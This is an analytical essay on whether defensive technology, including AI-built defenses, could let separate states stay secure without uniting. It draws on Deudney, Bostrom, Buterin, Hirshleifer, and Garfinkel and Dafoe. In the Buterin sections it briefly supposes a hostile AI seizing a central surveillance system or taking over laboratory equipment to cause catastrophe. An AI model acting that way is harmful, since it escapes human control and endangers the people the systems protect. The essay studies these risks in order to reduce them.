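# Defensive Acceleration as an Alternative to Political Union Among States

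## When does anarchy between states become intolerable?

Defensive acceleration (d/acc) is a program for speeding up the development of technologies that protect more than they harm, preferably ones that do not concentrate power. Typical examples are vaccines that reach people sooner, software that repairs its own flaws and power grids that keep running under attack. Political theorists have long asked whether separate states can go on living side by side, with no authority above them, as their weapons improve. Some answer that past a certain level of destructive power, states must either unite or expect a catastrophe. Artificial intelligence (AI) may bring that level closer by making it easier to design pathogens, break into computers or direct swarms of drones. AI may also speed up protection, and supporters of defensive acceleration hope that states could then stay safe enough without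 uniting.

In international relations, "anarchy" means that no common authority stands above the states, not that there is disorder. States under anarchy trade, sign treaties and often keep the peace for generations, but a state under attack has no police to call. *Realism and Peaceful Change*, published by E-International Relations, quotes the political scientist Joseph Grieco's description of a world with no "overarching authority to prevent others from using violence". Hierarchy is order through subordination, and its extreme form would be a world state, a central government with a monopoly of force over the whole planet. A union differs from both because its member states bind one another with shared, authoritative restraints but do not submit to a single ruler. The United States was one such union between 1787 and 1861. Its states had given up much of their autonomy, but the federal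 government held no monopoly of legitimate force.

### Deudney's claim

Realists, the dominant school in the field, mostly treat anarchy as a permanent condition that prudent states learn to live with. Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, asks how large an area anarchy can cover and still be tolerable. He calls his answer republican security theory because it draws on writers on republics, from ancient Greece to the American founding. *Bounding Power* (Deudney 2007) starts from the premise that insecurity comes from "the absence of restraint on violent power".

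Geographical barriers and a lack of advanced weapons both restrain violence, and where neither exists, people have to construct political restraints, as Takashi Inoguchi (2008) explains in a review of Deudney's *Bounding Power*. Geography and technology determine what Deudney calls violence interdependence, or how much violent harm actors can do to one another. In an interview with Theory Talks, *Theory Talk #60*, he grades it as absent, weak, strong or intense.

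The Inca and Ming rulers of the fifteenth century could not harm each other, so neither suffered from the lack of a government over both. Neighboring kingdoms in early modern Europe could raid and besiege one another, but their armies moved at walking pace and a lost battle seldom finished a state. Deudney considers anarchy tolerable, if at times "nasty and brutish", when violence interdependence, the capacity of actors to harm one another, is weak or even strong. When it is intense, as it is among people in a single town who could kill each other any night, he holds that anarchy and security are incompatible and that people need real government. Steamships, bombers and missiles increased violence interdependence by bringing distant peoples within reach of each other, and so, Deudney argues, the area that needs government has grown from the city toward the planet.

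In his account, governments can threaten the people under them as gravely as anarchy does. Wherever violence interdependence is high, security therefore requires some form of union that avoids both anarchy and a world state.

Deudney's scale has no unit of measurement. A medieval frontier and a nuclear standoff are easy to place on it, but the line between "strong" and "intense", on which the whole argument depends, is a matter of judgment. The scale also measures capability but not intent. France and the United States could do each other terrible damage, yet hardly anyone in either country worries about it. A defender of Deudney can correctly reply that intentions change faster than arsenals, but then his claim is about long-run risk rather than how safe a given pair of states is today.

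### The nuclear case

Deudney based his nuclear argument partly on the work of the realist John Herz. In *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State*, Herz (1957) treated the state as a protective unit that people obeyed because its "hard shell" of fortified frontiers and armies kept enemies out. Gunpowder had produced this unit by breaking the walls of castles and towns, which moved protection outward to the borders of larger territories. The ability to defend those borders became part of what it meant to be a state. Herz points out that the League of Nations rejected Liechtenstein because it lacked this ability, whereas the United Nations hardly considers it when admitting members.

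Aircraft could fly over a state's defensive shell, and nuclear weapons made such attacks decisive. A few people had foreseen this problem long before. Herz cites Benjamin Franklin, who watched a balloon rise over Paris in 1783 and wondered what prince could afford enough troops to defend his whole country against ten thousand men descending from the clouds.

Herz later took some of this back. *Polity* introduced his article *The Territorial State Revisited* (Herz, 1968) as a retraction by a scholar who had perhaps declared the nation-state dead too soon. Stirk (2005), in *John H. Herz*, adds that Herz came to think realists had underestimated how precarious and violent the earlier balance-of-power era had been. Neither correction shows that states have regained the territorial protection Herz said they had lost. States have outlived his forecast, but the nuclear powers remain open to destruction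 from the air.

The abundance and speed of nuclear weapons matter most to Deudney. *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* recounts that in the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads, with explosive power equal to several tonnes of TNT for every person alive, and mounted many of them on missiles that can reach any place on Earth in under an hour. Research in the 1970s and 1980s found that soot from burning cities could also dim the sun and ruin harvests for years, even in the attacker's country.

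States have traditionally protected their people by gathering as much force as they can and using it when necessary. Deudney thinks this works only where violence is scarce and slow, so that a state can lose a battle, call up reserves and fight on. When either side can do decisive damage in an afternoon, there is no time to call up reserves, and massing more weapons adds to the danger. He infers that violence interdependence has become intense worldwide, and that the world should expect either a catastrophic war or an exit from anarchy.

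Nuclear weapons make it necessary for states to leave anarchy, but they also block the usual way of doing so, which is conquest. Deudney (2016), in *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, observes that states mostly formed when one group became militarily dominant and subdued everyone else in reach. Nuclear weapons make a rival easy to destroy but very hard to conquer, since a weak state with a few warheads can burn the conqueror's cities before it falls. States have also consolidated to meet an outside enemy, but humanity as a whole has none.

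Deudney proposes to get around the impasse through gradual mutual restraint among states, with fewer weapons at the ready and longer delays before anyone could use them. Inoguchi doubts that the process is clear enough, and asks how the world could get there without the bloodshed and rigid hierarchy that the theory is meant to avoid. Deudney once thought that the shock of a nuclear attack might bring about reform, but by 2016 he thought it might as easily set off another arms race.

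### Deterrence and arms control

Many strategists accept that nuclear weapons have left every state open to destruction, but deny that states must therefore unite. They rely on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation. Kenneth Waltz, the most influential realist of the late Cold War, argued that a government considering an attack weighs what it might gain against what it might lose. If its opponent has nuclear weapons, it might lose its cities, and no conquest is worth that. The mere possibility of retaliation is enough to deter it, so a state needs only a modest force that would survive a first strike. On this view, intense violence interdependence, which Deudney thinks makes anarchy intolerable, keeps anarchy peaceful.

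Stirk notes that Waltz found the world of two superpowers more predictable than what came before, while Herz found it less so. Herz worried that even if both sides want to avoid a suicidal war, each must still allow for the possibility that the other will act irrationally, then for what the other may do because it is making the same allowance, and so on, until neither can rely on any calculation. Waltz has a good answer as long as both sides can retaliate after any attack, because striking first is then ruinous whatever either side believes about the other.

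Deterrence thus depends heavily on whether the retaliatory force would survive, and Albert Wohlstetter had already warned against complacency about this in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. He wrote that deterrence in the 1960s would be "neither inevitable nor impossible", and that its requirements were stringent, especially for forces based close to the enemy. Submarines later eased the problem, because seawater hides them. In 2016, Deudney saw growing signs that better computing and cheap underwater drones had ended this concealment. The nuclear powers have kept building missile submarines, so their navies evidently disagree, but he has identified a way that progress in sensing and computing could weaken deterrence without any new warheads. Deterrence also has a gap when the attacker is a cult or terrorist group, which may have no territory to threaten and may not care about retaliation.

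Advocates of arms control accept deterrence but distrust it. They point to accidents, complex command systems and leaders who must decide in minutes, and they want states to agree on limits that make a sudden war less likely. They aim to moderate anarchy between states without ending it. Their substantial record includes bans on nuclear tests, treaties that keep nuclear weapons out of Antarctica, orbit and the seabed, and a series of agreements between Washington and Moscow that eventually led to deep cuts. Much of this has since collapsed, and New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026.

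Deudney quotes the strategist Colin Gray's explanation that arms control is "impossible when necessary, and unnecessary when possible", but he himself blames the states for abandoning measures that worked. Each view has some historical support, since the treaties shrank the arsenals but did not survive the return of the hostility they were meant to contain.

The best evidence for deterrence is that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that record is compatible with very different levels of risk. If the chance of nuclear war were a constant 1 in 100 each year, the world would have about a 45 percent chance of avoiding one for eighty years. At 1 in 1,000, it would have about a 92 percent chance. Yet the higher rate implies a 63 percent chance of nuclear war in the next hundred years, and the lower one about 10 percent. Deudney thinks that what historians have learned about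 the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and about weapons accidents points toward the higher end of this range. But he also concedes that nobody has good grounds for confidence about how likely nuclear use is, which weakens his own prediction as well as everyone else's.

### Attack, defense and vulnerability

Nearly everyone in this debate assumes that a nuclear attack, once launched, will get through. That is reasonable for large missile salvos (whether missile defense could change this is a separate question), but it need not hold for every weapon. The offense-defense balance is the relative cost of attacking and defending, for a given pair of actors and a given objective. If an attacker must spend 3 dollars to overcome each dollar spent defending a target, the balance is 3 to 1 in the defender's favor. A defender who spends 10 billion dollars then forces the attacker to spend 30 billion, which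 would discourage most rivals but might not discourage a much richer one.

The definition has to include the attacker's objective because the ratio between the same two states can vary greatly with the aim. Nuclear weapons favor the attacker if the aim is to destroy a city and the defender if the aim is to annex a country. This combination is Deudney's blocked exit from anarchy. The number of targets matters too. If guarding a city costs 1 and attacking it costs 3, the defender has a 3-to-1 advantage at each city, but a country with ten cities must spend 10 to guard them all, while an attacker who needs to hit only one spends 3. Franklin raised the same problem with balloons when he asked what prince could afford enough troops to defend his whole country against soldiers landing from the air.

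Defense in the strict sense blocks an attack. Resilience is the ability to keep working during an attack and to recover after it. In the case of a power grid, keeping intruders out of the control system is defense, spare transformers and hospital generators provide resilience, and a promise to black out the attacker's capital in return is deterrence. A rough formula shows where each of them acts:

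expected harm = number of attacks × chance that an attack succeeds × damage from a success

Deterrence reduces the number of attacks, defense reduces their chance of success, and resilience reduces the damage from those that succeed. If defenses stop nine attacks in ten and resilience halves the damage from the tenth, the average attack does one twentieth of the harm it otherwise would. This average is a reasonable first estimate for most weapons, but a poor guide where a single success would be a catastrophe.

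Deterrence does not reduce violence interdependence, which is what Deudney's theory is about, because two states that deter each other perfectly can still destroy each other. Defense and resilience do reduce it, since the harm one actor can do to another depends as much on the target's protection as on the weapon. They would be material restraints in Inoguchi's sense, providing through engineering the protection that oceans and mountains once provided naturally. If AI increases the power to harm, could defenses built with AI reduce vulnerability far enough, and soon enough, for anarchy between states to remain tolerable?

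## What does defensive acceleration propose?

Defensive acceleration grew out of differential technological development, a policy the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002. Under this policy, people would slow down the development of dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom pointed out that the policy makes sense even to someone who thinks humanity will eventually invent everything it can, because the order in which inventions arrive still matters. A vaccine that arrives five years before an engineered virus saves people who would die if it arrived five years after the virus. If protection cannot come first, shortening the delay still reduces the time in which the world has to rely on luck.

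Some of his applications are easy to accept. He wants scientists to avoid laser isotope separation, a technique that could make it cheaper to enrich uranium for bombs, and to hesitate before speeding up DNA synthesis machines. He also wants them to work on monitoring disease outbreaks and detecting secret weapons programs. But he admits that the policy is hard to carry out, because people must judge what a technology will do before they have it.

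Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues at the University of Oxford developed the principle further in 2022, describing how it could reduce the harm technology does to society. A year later Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the blockchain Ethereum, renamed it defensive acceleration and tied it to a political aim.

### Buterin's program

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto calling for faster technological progress almost without reservation. Buterin (2023) replied the next month with *My techno-optimism*. He agrees with Andreessen that delay does harm, but he thinks the direction of progress matters as much as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not produce the right direction. He observes that the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol and acted on it. He named his position "d/acc", where the "d" can stand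 for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential.

Buterin divides protection into four domains. Physical defense includes air and missile defense, but he thinks resilient infrastructure is the most underrated part, because broken supply chains would probably kill more people in a nuclear war than blast and radiation. He wants homes and villages to be able to produce their own power and food so that they can keep functioning when larger systems fail, as Ukraine stayed online through Starlink satellites when Russia attacked its networks. Biological defense includes cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks in wastewater, and vaccines that local laboratories can make from published instructions.

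The other two domains concern computers and communication. Buterin separates them by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Everyone agrees when someone breaks into a bank account, so protecting against this falls under cyber defense, which includes encryption, secure chips, and software that isolates programs from one another. Scams and misinformation are harder to identify, so he puts them under information defense. His favorite example is Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to posts. Its algorithm displays notes that people across the political spectrum rate as helpful, so no central office has to decide what is true.

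Vitalik Buterin is uneasy about weapons, including those that a country builds for its own protection. In a 2024 interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, he remarked that an engineer might start making military technology to help Ukraine and find a year later that something completely different was happening in Gaza. He wrote in 2023 that enthusiasm for military technology seems to require believing that the strongest power will reliably be on the right side. States have always defended themselves mainly with armies, so applying his program to them means including military hardware that he has doubts about.

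Buterin (2025) restated the program in *d/acc* that January and considered what would happen if people kept only two of its three parts (defense, decentralization and acceleration).

Without the "defensive" part, the proposal would be to spread powerful technology widely, regardless of whether it helps attackers or defenders. This might prevent a dictatorship, but if attack is easy, Buterin expects a constant risk that a catastrophe will happen or that someone will offer protection and then stay in charge permanently. Deudney reaches a similar conclusion about anarchy where violence interdependence is intense.

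If defensive acceleration were not also decentralized, people would accept central control for the sake of safety. Buterin objects that central authority is often the source of the danger. He says research funded by several governments may have caused the Covid pandemic, though this is disputed. His stronger example is that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air.

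Without "acceleration", people would try to stay safe by holding technology back. They would lose the benefits of progress, and whoever cheated would get ahead. Buterin concedes that restraint has worked so far with nuclear weapons, but he says it cannot work forever. Nuclear weapons are a large exception, because Bostrom counts only nine nuclear-armed states more than seventy years after Hiroshima and partly credits international treaties.

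### Programs and money

Buterin's essay appealed to people on both sides of a bitter argument about AI. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, said it might be the only piece of writing that both Andreessen and a well-known account warning of human extinction had shared with approval. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) read the essay as a synthesis of ideas that people often think are in tension.

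The startup incubator Entrepreneur First soon opened a program for companies working on defensive acceleration. The program paid founders' living expenses for twelve weeks while they looked for partners and ideas, in return for an option to invest $250,000 in each company. It then prepared them for another twelve weeks to raise money from other investors. Entrepreneur First's cofounder Matt Clifford, who had helped lead the first international AI Safety Summit, called defensive acceleration one of the most important ideas in the world.

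A much larger sum came unexpectedly, before defensive acceleration had its name. In 2021 the makers of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, gave Buterin a large share of their coins, and he passed many of them to CryptoRelief, an Indian Covid relief fund. He expected the fund to get at most $25 million for them, but it got 470 million USDC, a digital currency worth about a dollar per unit. CryptoRelief spent more than half on the Covid response and medical infrastructure in India. Another part went to Balvi, which pays for open-source work on airborne disease: air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, better masks, cheap tests and vaccines.

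In November 2024 Ethereum's developer conference included a one-day d/acc summit, with topics ranging from biological defense to resilient infrastructure and decentralized AI (Buterin, 2024, *The d/acc Vision*). By May 2026 Buterin was also speaking of "sanctuary technology", which *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) describes as systems that provide safety and coordination without taking away individual freedom.

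Critics have asked Buterin who will pay for defensive technology. A company can charge for a patented drug, but it is harder to make money from a vaccine recipe that anyone may copy, and his wish to avoid central control rules out many ordinary business models. He has experimented with ways for large groups to fund public goods. He also suggests making the owners of computers and laboratories liable if an AI takes over their equipment and causes a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it. He guesses that many neglected measures against airborne disease would need at most $5 billion from governments.

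The d/acc label can also attract people who do not intend to change what they do. Vitalik Buterin told 80,000 Hours that when he recommends something to Ethereum developers, their behavior changes by perhaps 10 percent, and the other 90 percent is a new description of what they were already doing. He has noticed that some people who call themselves d/acc openly say they work on offense. The number of projects using the name is therefore a poor measure of how much protection the program has produced.

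### The vulnerable world

Bostrom himself doubts that better protection will always be enough. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one so far by luck.

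He illustrates this with nuclear weapons. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. But nobody knew that when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, secrecy would have failed, since any capable student could have rediscovered the method. No government could have removed all the glass and metal from circulation. Threats of punishment would have stopped most people, but a few would have destroyed cities whatever the penalty.

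The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition has three features:

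- States cannot watch their populations closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have very diverse motives, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Two of the dangers Bostrom describes bear most directly on relations between states. In one, mass destruction becomes easy for small groups. If five moderately skilled people could make a small nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive, but if they could make a germ that kills billions after a single release, he thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years. In the other, only powerful states can do the damage, but they have strong reasons to do it, for instance because missile submarines have become easy to track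 and a first strike looks safe.

He considers preventive policing as a defense against small groups. A state would detect and stop an attack while someone is still preparing it. In his most extreme illustration, everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI analyzes the recordings in real time, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He estimates that such a system could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of world output if it cost about $140 per person a year.

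Domestic policing does not stop governments from attacking each other, and a single government that refused to police its citizens could expose everyone else to a pandemic. Bostrom therefore also considers global governance strong enough to compel states on matters of survival. It could ban a weapon and inspect every country, or keep its own arsenal in case someone cheated. Under his hypothesis, a single dominant superpower could fill this role, though Deudney would reject that as hierarchy.

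Bostrom does not recommend that the world build any of this, and he warns that a harmful ideology might capture a world government and prevent anyone from trying an alternative. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also accepts that a period of vulnerability ends once people can afford to keep the weapon from doing unacceptable damage. His disagreement with Buterin is thus largely about how often protection will arrive in time. Bostrom thinks differential development can gain time but cannot solve the problem where the protective technology is much harder to build than the destructive one.

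### Armor for the sheep

Buterin wants defenders to "armor the sheep" more and "hunt down all the wolves" less. Hunting wolves means finding dangerous people and stopping them before they act, as Bostrom's freedom tags would. Armoring the sheep means making potential victims harder to hurt, whoever the attacker is. For example, an air filter removes a virus from a room without anyone first having to identify whether it came from a bat, a careless laboratory or a terrorist.

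Buterin (2025) gives two reasons for this preference in *My response to AI 2027*, a reply to a scenario in which one AI comes to dominate the world. Without a hegemon, nobody has the power to hunt everywhere. A state that tries to monitor or disarm people abroad will alarm other states, whereas installing filters in Paris does not threaten anyone in Beijing. This is a form of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself can make others less safe. Buterin also fears that a hostile AI could seize a central system of surveillance and control and use it to attack the people it was meant to protect.

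He does not expect armor to be perfect, but he argues that even a high chance of an attack partly failing could deter a powerful attacker. That is plausible for a government or an AI with a strong position to lose, but there are a few people whom no threat would deter.

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization would reduce the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows even roughly how destructive such a technology would be. Suppose that one attacker could kill anywhere from a million to a billion people, a range of three tenfold steps, with each step equally likely, and that without countermeasures every case in this range would end in devastation. Halving the number of attackers shifts the outcome by about 0.3 of a step (the base-10 logarithm of 2), or a tenth of the range, and so removes about a tenth of the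 risk. Halving the damage from each attack has the same effect. Protection that reduced the damage a hundredfold would cover two of the three steps and remove two thirds of the risk. On these assumptions, modest protection helps about as little as modest policing, and a large reduction in risk requires defenses that cut the harm by a factor of ten or more.

### From communities to states

Buterin writes mostly about individuals and communities, who might carry a pocket air tester or make vaccines in their own town. The conclusion that states need not unite extends his argument, though he gives some basis for it. He told 80,000 Hours that governments fear other governments much as citizens fear their own, and that people who might accept their own government as ruler of the world would balk at one picked at random. In 2023 he objected that plans for a single international AI project could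 lead to a "minimal AI world government". In each of nine small polls he had run among his social media followers, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay in advanced AI to a monopoly, whether by a company, a government or an international body. But he supports treaties on AI hardware, so he does not think states can do without binding agreements.

Applied to states, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

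1. Free and separate political communities survive where defense is easy. Where attack is easy, they tend to end in general war and then rule by the strongest. (Empirical.)
2. People can steer technology well enough for protection to arrive before the weapons it has to stop, or soon after. (Empirical.)
3. AI can make defense easy enough to keep the harm that states and small groups can do within tolerable limits. (Empirical, except that "tolerable" is a political judgment.)
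4. States can build these defenses without a common authority, and without frightening one another into an arms race or a war. (Partly empirical and partly political.)
5. States that are safe enough from one another have no overriding reason to accept a hegemon or a union. (Political.)
6. Therefore separate states need neither submit to a hegemon nor unite.

Buterin supports the claim about free communities with examples from geography. Mountains helped Switzerland keep its independence and unusually decentralized government, and sheltered the stateless peoples of Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia. On the open Eurasian steppe, where riders could attack from any direction, people had to conquer or be conquered. He adds that sea powers such as Britain, which were hard to invade, tended to be freer and more interested in trade.

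These examples are suggestive, but he chose them to illustrate a point, and two of them count against the conclusion about states. Switzerland's cantons formed a federal state in 1848, a year after a civil war among them, so the mountains that kept foreign armies out did not make union unnecessary inside. The sea protected British liberty at home, but Britain used its navy to build the largest empire in history, conquering people who lacked comparable defenses. The argument works between states only if protection reaches the weak as well as the strong.

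The claim that safe states have no overriding reason to unite also depends on how much danger people would accept to keep their own state. Bostrom observes that someone who values living in a sovereign state may still reasonably prefer a world government if the alternative is a nuclear holocaust. A person who thinks defense will reduce the yearly chance of catastrophe to one in a million can easily choose independence. If they thought defense would reduce it only to one in a hundred, they might choose union even though they value sovereignty just as much.

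## How good must defense be, and does it gain as both sides spend more?

Whether defenses built with AI could keep anarchy tolerable depends partly on how much risk people will tolerate. Deudney's scale of violence interdependence has no unit, but a yearly probability of catastrophe can supply one. It is roughly

yearly risk = number of capable actors × yearly chance that each one attacks × share of attacks that get through

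In an invented example, ten states could each launch an attack that would ruin civilization, each has a 1 percent chance of trying in any year, and defenses stop 90 percent of attempts. The yearly risk is 10 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 percent, which gives a 63 percent chance of catastrophe over a century, as in the earlier nuclear example. To keep the risk per century to no more than 10 percent, the yearly risk must fall to about 0.1 percent, so defenses must stop about 99 percent of attempts.

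Now suppose cheap AI tools give a thousand groups the same capability and the same 1 percent chance of using it. They would launch about ten attacks a year. To hold the yearly risk at 1 percent, defenses would have to stop 99.9 percent of them, and to hold it at 0.1 percent, 99.99 percent. Each tenfold increase in the number of capable groups cuts the share of attacks that defenses can miss by a factor of ten.

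It would be hard to confirm that a defense was this good, because one that lets through 3 percent of attacks will still stop a hundred in a row about one time in twenty. The formula treats each actor's chance of attacking as fixed, although a government that expects to fail may not attack.

### When fighting decides too much

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1995) studies the stability of anarchy with a model in which each participant divides its effort between producing things and fighting to seize or defend resources. The model covers more than states, and its examples in a book chapter of the same title (Hirshleifer, 2009) include international struggles over resources, Chicago gangs, gold-rush claim jumpers and elephant seals.

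The outcome of fighting depends on a formula that Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, took over from the economist Gordon Tullock:

p1 / p2 = (C1 / C2)^m

C1 and C2 are the two sides' fighting efforts, and p1 and p2 are their chances of winning, or their shares of the prize. Hirshleifer first called the exponent m the "mass effect parameter" and later "decisiveness", as Caruso notes in *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict*. When m is high, a modest lead in effort brings a lopsided result. A side that puts in twice the other's effort wins 59 percent of the prize when m is 0.5, 67 percent when m is 1, and 89 percent when m is 3.

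According to Hirshleifer, anarchy lasts only if decisiveness is low enough that returns to fighting diminish strongly, and if incomes stay above the minimum that participants need to survive. Hausken (2006), in *The stability of anarchy and breakdown of production*, writes that anarchy in Hirshleifer's model breaks down when decisiveness exceeds one.

The value m = 1 is a natural dividing line because a lead shrinks with each round of fighting when m is below 1 and grows until one side rules when m is above 1. Suppose that two sides each put the same fraction of their land's output into fighting, and that one starts with 60 percent of the land. Its effort is then 1.5 times the other's. If m is 0.5, it has 55 percent of the land after one round and about 53 percent after two, and the two sides drift toward equality. If m is 2, it has 69 percent after one round, 84 percent after two and 96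 percent after three, and soon the other side has almost nothing.

The income condition can fail even when neither side is winning. In the simplest version of the model, which Caruso sets out, two sides pool what they produce and divide it according to fighting effort. If each has 100 units of resources and the exponent m is 1, each puts 50 into fighting and has an income of 50. By the same reasoning, the share put into fighting is m/(1 + m) for other values of m, so each side's income is about 67 when m is 0.5 and 33 when m is 2. If people need 40 to live, both sides starve when m is 2, even though their armies are evenly matched.

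Caruso also describes Hirshleifer's paradox of power. When m is 1 and one side has 120 units and the other 80, each puts 50 into fighting and they end with equal incomes, because the poorer side gives up less by fighting. A rich state therefore cannot assume that it will outspend a poorer rival.

Decisiveness was low in the early modern Europe that Deudney describes, where losing a battle seldom destroyed a state. But contestants in Hirshleifer's model fight to take resources, whereas nuclear weapons make a rival easy to destroy and hard to conquer. Two nuclear powers could therefore meet his condition for stable anarchy and still ruin each other, so his model is a better guide to the risk of conquest under anarchy than to the risk of catastrophe.

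Hausken reaches the opposite conclusion about stability when each side is a group with a collective action problem, in which each member would rather leave the fighting to the others. Fighting and production can then coexist even when fighting is highly decisive and income requirements are strict. But as decisiveness rises, the balance becomes easier to upset and fewer separate groups can survive. In both models, technology that makes fighting less decisive improves small states' prospects.

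The ratio formula has an awkward consequence, which Hirshleifer pointed out himself: total peace is impossible. If neither side spends anything on fighting, the first to spend even a little takes the whole prize. He therefore proposed a second formula, in which success depends on the difference between the two efforts:

p1 = 1 / (1 + exp(k(C2 − C1)))

He thought it suited conflicts with sanctuaries and refuges, poor information and victors who tire. Under it, a side that spends nothing still keeps part of the prize. The parameter k measures how strongly a lead in effort counts. If k is 0.04 and the prize is worth 100, the first unit either side spends on fighting gains it only one unit of the prize, so neither has a reason to begin and both keep 50. Buterin's "armor for the sheep" could have this effect between states if it gave each of them assets that no attacker could easily reach.

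### Scaling up attack and defense together

AI is likely to strengthen both sides at once, so a defender needs to know what happens when attack and defense grow together. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, start from a general function,

expected success = F(A, D)

where A is what the attacker invests and D is what the defender invests. Success can mean the area of land captured, the number of missiles that hit or simply victory. Investment can be money, but it can also be a capability such as the number of tanks or the number of software flaws a team can find.

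Garfinkel and Dafoe use this function to derive a measure called the ratio-for-success. It is D divided by the smallest A that achieves a chosen level of success against that D, so a higher ratio means an easier attack. If the attacker must outspend the defender 3 to 1, the ratio is one third. Earlier writers on the offense-defense balance often treated such a ratio as the same at every level of spending, but Garfinkel and Dafoe let it vary with D.

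A wall illustrates why the effect of both sides spending more should vary. Half a wall is nearly useless because an attacker can walk around it, so a country that doubles its spending and closes the gap gets far more than double the protection. In 1940, the German army went around the Maginot Line, which France, partly because of the cost, had not extended along its border with Belgium. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

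They apply the same idea to zero-days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose that a system contains N flaws, that the two sides search independently, and that one unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none remain. Up to that limit, the attacker can expect to hold

zero-days = A × (N − D) / N

The attacker finds A flaws, and the defender has missed a fraction (N − D)/N of them. With ten flaws, the results are as follows.

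| Defender's effort | Expected zero-days if the attacker matches it | Attacker's effort needed to expect one zero-day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | no effort is enough |

When both sides search only a little for flaws, they mostly find different ones, and the attacker benefits. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this gap exploitation. With more searching, the defender finds most of the flaws and leaves few for the attacker to find alone, which they call defensive saturation. As both sides invest more, the ratio-for-success rises from 0.9 to 2.5 and then falls back to 0.9. This is offensive-then-defensive scaling, in which growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

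The attacker's expected number of zero-days peaks when each side finds half of the flaws, and a large system may be far from that point. In a system with 10,000 flaws, if each side improves from finding 100 to finding 200, the expected number rises from 99 to 196. Past the peak the number falls, but it can remain dangerous even when both sides find nearly all the flaws. If each finds 9,900 of the 10,000, the attacker still has about 99 zero-days, and Stuxnet, an American and Israeli operation, needed only four in Windows to get into an Iranian nuclear plant.

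The model could understate the defender's chances, because attackers and defenders who use similar AI tools may find the same flaws. It could also overstate them, because it adds no new flaws during the search and treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. In practice, programmers keep writing new code, and repairs take time to reach users. How AI has affected the discovery and repair of real flaws has to be measured.

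Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion. A defender who does not know where the attack will come spreads troops evenly along a front, while the attacker concentrates on a few points. Suppose the front has ten points, each with room for one unit of troops per side, and the attacker loses two soldiers for every defender at the point of attack. If each side has two units, the defender has 0.2 at each point. The attacker fills two points, loses 0.4 at each and gets 1.2 units through. If each side has five units, the defender has 0.5 at each point, which is enough to stop a full unit, so no attackers get through.

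The defender in this case is safe at half of full coverage because half-strength troops can hold a position. The software defender has to find nearly every flaw, since finding one does nothing to close another. Defenders therefore need much less investment to be safe where partial protection at each point is already strong.

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together produce offensive-then-defensive scaling:

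- Full coverage of any single point of attack nearly eliminates the attacker's success there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a point where its own coverage substantially exceeds the defender's.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and has real effect if it succeeds at even one.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The second is the hard one to meet, because it requires a limited number of places to defend and a way to fill them all.

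### Missiles and drones

Missile defense shows what happens when a defender cannot fill every gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles. If each interceptor has a chance P of destroying its target, each missile that survives has a chance Q of hitting the ship, and the defender divides its interceptors evenly, then

expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

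Suppose P is 0.7, every surviving missile hits, and the ship fires two interceptors at each missile. Each missile then has a 9 percent chance of getting through. On average, 9 missiles hit in an attack of 100 against 200 interceptors, and 90 hit in an attack of 1,000 against 2,000. The defense stops 91 percent both times, but ten times as many missiles hit in the larger attack, so increasing both sides in proportion favors the attacker.

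The defender could escape this result with a wall of interceptors that no missile could pass. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible, because densely packed interceptors would interfere with and destroy one another, and a ship can carry only so many. They conclude that missile defense probably favors the attacker at every scale when both sides simply add missiles. But using better interceptors to raise P from 0.7 to 0.9 in the same example cuts the leakage from 9 percent to 1 percent, so actual interception rates will depend on interceptor quality as well as numbers.

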